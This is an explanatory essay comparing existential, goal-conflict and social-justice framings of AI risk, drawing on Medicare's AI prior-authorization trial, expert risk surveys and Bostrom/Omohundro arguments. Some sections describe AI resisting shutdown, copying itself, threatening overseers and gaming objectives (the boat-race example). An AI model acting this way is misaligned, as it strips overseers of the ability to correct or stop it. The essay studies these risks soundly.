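# Framings of advanced AI risk: existential, goal-conflict and social-justice concerns

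## What a framing is, and why ranking AI risks depends on it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including possible systems that would outperform people at most tasks. Researchers, companies, governments and campaigners who argue about its dangers tend to present them in one of three ways: as a threat to humanity's survival, as a clash between people's interests and the objectives pursued by machines or the organisations that run them, or as an injustice to those who bear the harm and have no say. Scholars of communication call such a presentation a framing. People who accept a framing usually also accept a particular remedy, and with it a view of which risk should get money, staff or legislation first.

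### One Medicare programme, described three ways

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year test in six states called WISeR. Doctors there who plan certain procedures, such as epidural steroid injections, must either get advance approval from a private company that uses AI and machine learning or face a review before Medicare pays. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), these companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims are instead paid the cost of their reviews.

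Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment had a rough start. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes a letter from CMS telling the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days against a limit of three. Hospitals in Washington State reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they had once completed in about two. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread denials and reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued for the records. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Federal officials argue that approval in advance can reduce fraud and contain costs, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and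 Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

Someone who sees an early sign of lost control here will point to GAO's conclusion that the programme's founding notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. A society that gives decisions away in small steps may find it hard to take them back. On this view, the remedy is to limit delegation by giving people the power to override the system or switch it off, and by testing a more capable system before trusting it with more. This is the most strained of the three descriptions, because CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and few people who fear for humanity's survival would cite Medicare first. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth fits a little better, since the plaintiffs allege that a tool named nH Predict overrode physicians' decisions, but that claim was still being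 litigated when Becker's Payer Issues published *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

If WISeR is framed as a badly chosen objective, the pay formula becomes the main concern. Patients want the care they need, and the companies earn money when Medicare does not pay. The remedy is then to rewrite the contract. CMS has already partly done this by withholding a company's payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal and by reducing its pay for poor quality scores.

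When the programme is framed as discrimination, the concern is that older and disabled patients face the delays while the companies share the savings, and that CMS launched the programme without sending it to Congress for review, which GAO held it should have done. The remedies are to give patients a say, make appeals easier, break down denial rates by group, or end the programme. The letters do not show how individual patients fared, so it is unknown whether denials affect one race or income group more than others.

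Some of what went wrong was simple incompetence. One company sent out blank or incomplete decision letters, and another missed the date for opening its online portal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms from incompetence from harms from misdirected competence, where a capable system does the wrong thing. Better software would fix the blank letters, but it would not fix the pay formula and might make the formula's effects worse.

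Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) measured an older case of discrimination in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied commercial software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The software predicts each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients have worse access to care, health systems spend less on them at the same level of illness, and the software underestimates how ill they are. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. At the score that triggers automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a corrected version, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the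 Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An engineer can correctly call that a badly chosen objective, and a civil-rights lawyer can correctly call it discrimination, but they will want different things. The engineer will be finished once the software predicts illness instead of cost, while the lawyer will go on to ask why Black patients get less care in the first place.

### Entman's four functions

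In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them more salient, that is, easier to notice, understand and remember. The selection promotes up to four things that a reader can look for in a text: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

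A text need not perform all four functions, and it can contain a frame without influencing any of its readers. What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman argues that news coverage of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War presented two options, war now or sanctions with war likely later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A list of AI risks can fail in the same way, because a risk left off the list cannot be ranked.

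### Framings, factual claims, communities and camps

Framings contain factual claims and forecasts, but they also contain more than these, so it helps to distinguish them from the framing itself. For example, it is a factual claim that WISeR's companies earn a share of averted expenses, and this is true whichever framing one prefers. The claim that AI systems will one day escape human control is a forecast.

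Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to do this at scale. They used a set of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises behind each one into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk and jobs mainly because their forecasts and causal beliefs differed. Values and definitions mattered far more in disagreements about AI's effect on human relationships. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about current technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. So two people can discuss the same danger in the same terms and still disagree about whether it is real.

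The result comes from one podcast focused on technical argument, so it may not apply to parliaments or newsrooms. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. This should concern people who rely on rankings, because they have to supply missing value judgements more often than missing facts.

A framing also differs from a research community, such as AI safety or AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) puts the difference between these two communities down mostly to emphasis: safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers concentrate on present systems and issues such as bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. (Häggström, a mathematician, says he leans towards the safety side.) Roytburg (2025),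 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one community or the other. Yet *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, identifies several research problems that both communities work on, so an author's community is a poor guide to the framing of a particular paper.

Political camps are defined even more loosely. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and researchers who already worked on AI's social harms attacked it for focusing on speculative risks. Such disputes produced two stereotypes, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe and challenge in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Each stereotype combines a framing with beliefs that need not go with it, such as beliefs about whether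 the excitement over recent AI is justified or how much power developers have over the outcome. Vocabulary adds to the confusion. Bristow and colleagues observe that if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased policing tool is not a safety matter even for the people it harms.

### The three framings side by side

The existential-risk framing presents advanced AI as something that could end human life or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. In this framing, everyone alive is at risk, and many versions also include the people who would otherwise have lived later. Advocates of this framing want action before the danger is visible, because humanity would have no second attempt after such a loss.

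Goal conflict covers any situation in which an AI system, or the organisation behind it, pursues an objective that clashes with the interests of the people affected. It is usually called misalignment when the system itself pursues something its designers or users did not intend. WISeR's pay formula is an example of goal conflict in an organisation, and the software may be doing exactly what its owners want.

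The social-justice framing treats AI risk as chiefly a question of who bears the harm, who gains and who decides. Its advocates start from existing inequality and ask what AI adds to it, including through systems that work as intended.

| | Existential risk | Goal conflict | Social justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Objectives that clash with the interests of the people affected | Harm to some groups while others gain and decide |
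| Cause | Capability that outruns human control | Poor stand-ins for what people want; bad incentives; unintended goals | Unequal power, and data and institutions that carry old inequality forward |
| Moral judgement | Nobody may gamble with everyone's future | Those who set or profit from an objective answer for its effects | People should not carry harms they had no say in |
| Remedy | Limits on dangerous development; research on control | Better objectives, changed incentives, human override | Rights, redress, a share in decisions, sometimes refusal |

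A person can hold all three framings at once. Goal conflict is often a step in the existential argument, as in Häggström's outline, which has three premises: machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, they could arrive before long, and unless people take care, they may develop goals at odds with human welfare. The argument fails without the last premise. Concern about goal conflict doesn't depend on the existential argument, though, because a badly chosen objective can harm a hospital without any superintelligence.

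Two other positions reject the contest between AI safety and AI ethics. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and regard attempts to slow it as the greater danger. Häggström treats them as a third pole in the quarrel. The other position comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, and they prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt, to drastic intervention. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that this view would stand even if AI began to improve itself, because benefits and risks appear when people deploy a system and many limits on its power lie outside the system. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is normal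 as the fundamental question. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription at once, so it is also a framing, and it includes a forecast that can be tested against events.

### Why arithmetic does not settle the order

Officials with fixed budgets and legislators with limited time have to put some risks first, and so do panels of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. It lists inequality and unemployment alongside races between developers and failures among interacting AI systems.

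The common way to compare such unlike things is to define risk as probability times severity. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives then equals a certainty of losing 100. But severity is itself a sum over people, and writing it out shows where the judgement enters:

risk = p × (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …)

Here p is the probability of the event, each h is the harm to one person, and each w is the weight given to that person's harm. In an invented example, a biased benefits system has a 90% chance of harming 100,000 poor claimants by one unit each, and an accident with an advanced system has a 1% chance of harming 20 million people by one unit each. With equal weights, the accident scores 200,000 and the benefits system 90,000. If the probabilities stay the same but the claimants' harm gets triple weight because they are worse off to begin with, the benefits system scores 270,000 and ranks first.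 If the calculation also includes a billion future people whom the accident would harm by one unit each, the accident scores 10.2 million and ranks first again, still with the same probabilities.

These weights correspond to real differences in values. Bristow and colleagues attribute mainly utilitarian values to work on alignment, which seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They attribute prioritarian or egalitarian values to work on ethics, which puts those who carry the heaviest burdens first. Longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, is partly a position about w.

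The formula also needs a probability and a common unit for a death, a month's delay in treatment and a lost right. There is no agreed unit. Officials can count delays in Washington hospitals, but human extinction has no past frequency, so any figure for its probability is a judgement. A sum can also miss an injustice altogether. The corrected enrolment that Obermeyer and colleagues simulated has just as many places as the original, so a count of patients helped would show no difference between them.

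Wording can change which option people choose even when the expected outcomes are equal. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain; the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved is 200 either way, and 72% of subjects chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22% chose it.

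Anyone who has to make a ranking, or judge someone else's, can take the work in this order:

1. State the existential-risk, goal-conflict and social-justice cases, each at full strength.
2. Identify which framing a text uses, including the text that argues for the ranking.
3. Check whether attention to one kind of risk really takes concern, people or money away from another.
4. Trace the framings into laws, institutions and budgets.
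5. Find out whose perspectives are missing.
6. Rank the risks again with those perspectives included, keeping what someone has measured apart from what someone has only asserted.

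## Stating the existential-risk case

The existential-risk case has three premises and a conclusion about priorities:

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities at most tasks, perhaps within a few years.
2. Systems that capable could cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of control over their future.
3. This loss would be unlike any other, because humanity could never recover from it.
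4. Therefore even a small probability of it deserves priority.

Evidence can bear on claims 1 and 2. Whether someone accepts claims 3 and 4 depends mostly on how they value future people and how they weigh very small probabilities.

### More capable than people, and out of control

Support for the first premise grew quickly in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced new mathematical results in October, and that a headline in *Le Monde* quoted the reaction "They have annihilated my field of research". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

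The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model, which is reason to take the speed-up seriously but also to treat the model with caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No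 Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

These forecasts are about capability, and the argument that catastrophe could follow depends on the second premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes misuse and accidents from loss of control. The concern about misuse is mostly about weapons. In one demonstration, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

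The more common argument is about loss of control, and it begins with AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the next one easier, until the system is far more intelligent than people. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The system's users then discover that it isn't doing what they meant, and try to correct it or switch it off. It resists, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. By then it is better than its users at planning, persuasion and finding security holes, so they don't get another chance to correct it.

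### Why extinction would be unlike other disasters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. This definition would include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it, but not a war that killed a billion people if the survivors could rebuild.

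The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think the opposite.

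Bostrom calculates that 10 quadrillion people (10¹⁶) could still be born if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. Extinction would prevent all of those lives. Some forms of permanent disempowerment would too, though others would leave many people alive and even comfortable. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about that.

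### Sudden takeover and slow decline

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as an AI takeover, from accumulative existential risk. In the accumulative case, AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each do limited damage, but each also weakens the institutions that people would need to recover from the others. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

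In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and any firm or government that holds back falls behind those that do not. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes give a rough idea of what may follow. People could keep the vote but find that it has less and less effect.

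In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor argues that humanity could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly or gradually, and that this outcome may be more likely than not. The contributor proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

The slower routes are easier to connect with harms researchers can already observe, such as fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. Showing that these harms would together cause permanent damage is difficult, because societies have recovered from many bad periods and the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes has never happened.

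### What a small probability is worth

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion usually relies on probability times severity, or expected loss. The probabilities here are only an illustration. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is 80,000 deaths. Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives change both results enormously:

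| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, people now alive | Expected loss with future people included |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 100 billion |

Now suppose that a disease will certainly kill a million people, and the same official has to decide which problem comes first. If only people now alive count, AI ranks far above the disease at a probability of 1% and below it at 0.001%. The order switches at one in 8,000. If future people count too, it switches at one in 10 billion, so AI ranks first at almost any probability anyone is likely to propose.

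Because there are no past extinctions to count, the official has no method for determining whether the true probability is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, even though switching from one figure to the other reverses the ranking.

The calculation also leaves out whether any programme would reduce the risk. However large the risk is, a programme would save people only if it lowered the probability. A cut from 1% to 0.99%, for example, would save 800,000 people in expectation.

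Letting tiny probabilities decide leads to a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a large reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours paying. Anyone who sets a budget this way will end up following whoever claims the largest payoff. Tiny probabilities also support opposite choices. Delaying AI might prevent extinction, but it might also delay a discovery that would have stopped a future pandemic, and nobody can say which one-in-a-billion chance is larger.

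Many defenders answer that the probability isn't tiny. Worrying about a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe takes no exotic reasoning, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. Others point out that ignoring small probabilities can also have absurd results. If a thousand separate decisions by AI companies each add 0.001% to the risk, an official who ignores anything that small will approve them all, and the total risk will be about 1%. This is a good argument against a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't show that the actual risk is 1%. Defenders mostly rely on expert judgement to support a figure like that.

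### What experts estimate

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the odds that AI causes a catastrophe. Some count only literal extinction as "doom", while others include lesser catastrophes, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Surveys at least use fixed wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers people who attended a summit on existential security. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes a question that the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023, along with its results.

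| Respondents | Date | Outcome they judged | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 summit attendees (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*) | February 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |
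| 1,321 AI researchers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", no date | 5% |

The panel's estimates are the newest, and they depend heavily on the first premise. In the "rapid" scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. In the "slow" scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the share is roughly 30%. But the question was about catastrophe, not extinction, and about 800 million deaths would meet its threshold. A 10% chance of at least 800 million deaths is an expected loss of at least 80 million lives, the same as in the 1% extinction example.

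The summit attendees gave a much higher figure, as one would expect from people who chose to work on this risk. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and they disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. In the comments beneath the survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time. Together those figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, so a headline about the same person's beliefs could report 35% or 9%, depending on whether it described takeover or extinction.

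The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. Anyone who uses "the expert estimate" in an expected-loss calculation has to choose between the mean and the median. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the framing of such questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and that three versions produced a median of 5% and the fourth a median of 10%.

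That reply addresses the question's wording but not who chose to answer it. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience answered an adapted version of the same question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Wording can also change answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for human-level AI shifted by more than 69 years when the survey described the milestone as full automation of labour.

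For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in June and July 2024 which one thing worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities. Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, while malicious use came first with 11%. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% disempowerment, so the share with worries of this general kind is somewhat larger. O'Donovan and colleagues see the result as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It shows that extinction was not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The survey had a 7.6% response rate and predates the advances behind the latest forecasts. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers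 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

Older forecasting exercises are useful mainly for showing how widely informed people can disagree. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Individual estimates ranged from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. For a population of 8 billion, that range runs from fewer than 8,000 expected deaths to about 3 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to bring together 22 people from opposite sides. The concerned group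 put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The most quoted estimates come from well-known individuals and are the hardest to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for extinction and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Klainerman cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time horizon, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic put the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*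 (Chivers, 2026) quotes remarks in which Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, gave no number but spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Since the models learned from much of the same text, their agreement is probably better evidence of what people have written than of the risk.

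### Do the objections defeat the case?

Swoboda and colleagues examine two popular objections besides the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some critics hold that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and gullibility. They argue that society already has good reasons to guard against these weaknesses, so it need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

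Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can both address human weaknesses and study extreme scenarios, and that they may need to study the scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most. They add that if every bad decision counts as human weakness, the objection becomes trivially true and gives no guidance. Their reply is logically convincing but less helpful to a funder who can give the next million to only one of the two. The objection still works as an argument about where the money would do more good.

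Other critics argue that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would depend on humans for energy, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran without people. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since described AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

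Swoboda and colleagues doubt that an off switch would work, because a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere, make itself essential to power grids and banks, or threaten anyone who tried to shut it down. They find it more promising to stop before building a superintelligence, but that requires people to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. No leading developer joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

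Events since then give the critics some support. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which shows that a government can act quickly when it wants to. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and some forecasters expect such a warning to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happens. But the June order came after both models were on the market. A warning would also do little against gradual disempowerment, which may involve no single event to react to.

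The reply about the off switch relies on a weak inference. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain, and then infer that it would find ways to get resources without human help, but intelligence alone does not provide physical resources such as a chip factory. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers from a database search on September 27, 2024, found this gap throughout the academic literature. Almost none of the papers discussed the infrastructure, money or politics that an out-of-control AI would depend on. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without evidence that machines could attain them. Many also calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows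 how to model, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look more precise than they are.

The review's criticism of the calculations applies to every percentage in the table of surveys. Its point about consciousness is a weaker objection, because the argument for loss of control doesn't require AI to be conscious. A chess program can beat people without feeling anything. On growth, the review draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that hardware gains and research productivity were declining. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence against a general slowdown, although physical limits could still slow progress later.

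Bareis and colleagues describe broad patterns without counting how many papers make each assumption, and they acknowledge that their databases miss part of the field. Their search came too early to include *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers the economic and political conditions they found missing. So the review shows that much of the published case is poorly supported, not that the danger is unreal.

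Bareis and colleagues also object to the longtermism behind parts of this literature. One paper in their sample recommends thinking of humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". Another calls it "utter folly" to think that anyone has obligations concerning what happens in a million years.

This criticism has more careful versions. If the calculation includes 10 quadrillion future people, they can outweigh almost any burden on people alive now, including those already badly off. Some philosophers deny that a person who never comes to exist has lost anything. Hardly anyone can predict what an action today will do in a century, let alone in a million years.

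Defenders can leave out future generations and keep much of the case. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected 80 million deaths, and a government that would act on that figure for a pandemic has the same reason to act on it for AI. This reply is strong, but it gives up most of premise 3. If only people now alive count, killing 8 billion is about twice as bad as killing 4 billion, and extinction is no longer in a category of its own. The date also starts to matter, because most of today's adults will have died of other causes by 2100. A catastrophe in the 2030s would therefore count for far more than one in the 2090s, so the ranking depends heavily on whether forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project are right.

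## Stating the goal-conflict case

The argument about loss of control assumes that a very capable system would pursue something people do not want. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained in *Science* how this could happen without malice or malfunction. Discussing machines that had learned to beat their programmers at draughts, he warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water, doesn't know the spell to stop it and nearly drowns.

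The disaster in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" happens only because the order is a bad one and nobody can step in before the damage is done. If the apprentice had known the spell to stop the broom, the flood would have been minor. Medicare officials gave the WISeR contractors a questionable pay formula, but the officials can rewrite the contract. Stepping in is harder when an AI works faster than its overseers or understands more than they do.

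### Intelligence, goals and means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, can become far stronger while its goal stays the same. Bostrom therefore rejects the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Some philosophers disagree because they think a fully rational agent who understood what was right would be moved to do it.

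If Bostrom is correct, intelligence alone won't make a system safe. But his thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. Developers train models on human writing, reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, so the resulting goals aren't random. Finding out how often this process produces a bad goal requires experiments.

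The second thesis is that different goals can lead a system to pursue the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. More computing power would also help it win more games. Bostrom extended the point to a wide range of final goals, nearly all of which make it useful to stay in operation, keep the same goal, become more intelligent and acquire resources. So a system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

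However, something can be useful to a system without being worth the effort or risk of getting it. A system that has to translate a letter by five o'clock gains almost nothing from a second data centre. A system weaker than the people around it will usually achieve more by cooperating, since they would shut it down if it tried anything else. The thesis therefore applies mainly to systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods and have a good chance of acting against people without being stopped.

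Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists that kind of consistency as one precondition of the argument. The review found strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs that AI systems would seek power, but no public example of a misaligned system doing so. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, none of them a sceptic. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

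Even in 2023, there was much better evidence of badly stated purposes. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Hadshar also counts the hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were. In one experiment she cites, when the stated goal was wrong, more capable systems strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, and sometimes the difference appeared very suddenly.

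### Ten units of effort

Suppose a delivery company's planning software has ten units of effort to divide between speed and safety, and the company scores it at one point per unit of speed. Software that maximises its score will put all ten units into speed. The scoring doesn't penalise safety directly, but each unit put into safety lowers the score by a point because it can't go into speed.

After some crashes, the company adds two points for each unit of safety. The software now puts all ten units into safety, and no parcels move. Any score that adds up fixed points per unit is highest when everything goes to one side, unless the points are equal, in which case every split scores the same. To get a sensible split, the company has to specify how speed and safety depend on each other. For example, it might decide that speed earns nothing unless safety gets at least three units. The software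 then puts three units into safety and seven into speed, and it will never add a fourth unit of safety, even if three are too few.

Perhaps the company doesn't know the right minimum. Its engineers think safe driving takes either three units or six, with equal probability, and they build that uncertainty into the software:

- With three units of safety, it earns seven points half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3.5 on average.
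- With six units, it earns four points for certain, so it chooses six.
- If it can ask someone first, it expects 5.5 points, the average of seven and four.

Asking is therefore worth up to 1.5 points to the software, but it would be worth nothing if the software were certain that three units were enough. This is why some researchers, notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want to build systems that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

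Uncertainty doesn't guarantee caution. If the engineers put the chance that six units are necessary at 40%, choosing three earns 4.2 points on average, and the software will take the gamble. With a penalty of 20 points for a failure, the average falls to minus 3.8, and the software goes back to choosing six. Someone still has to set that penalty by deciding how bad a crash is.

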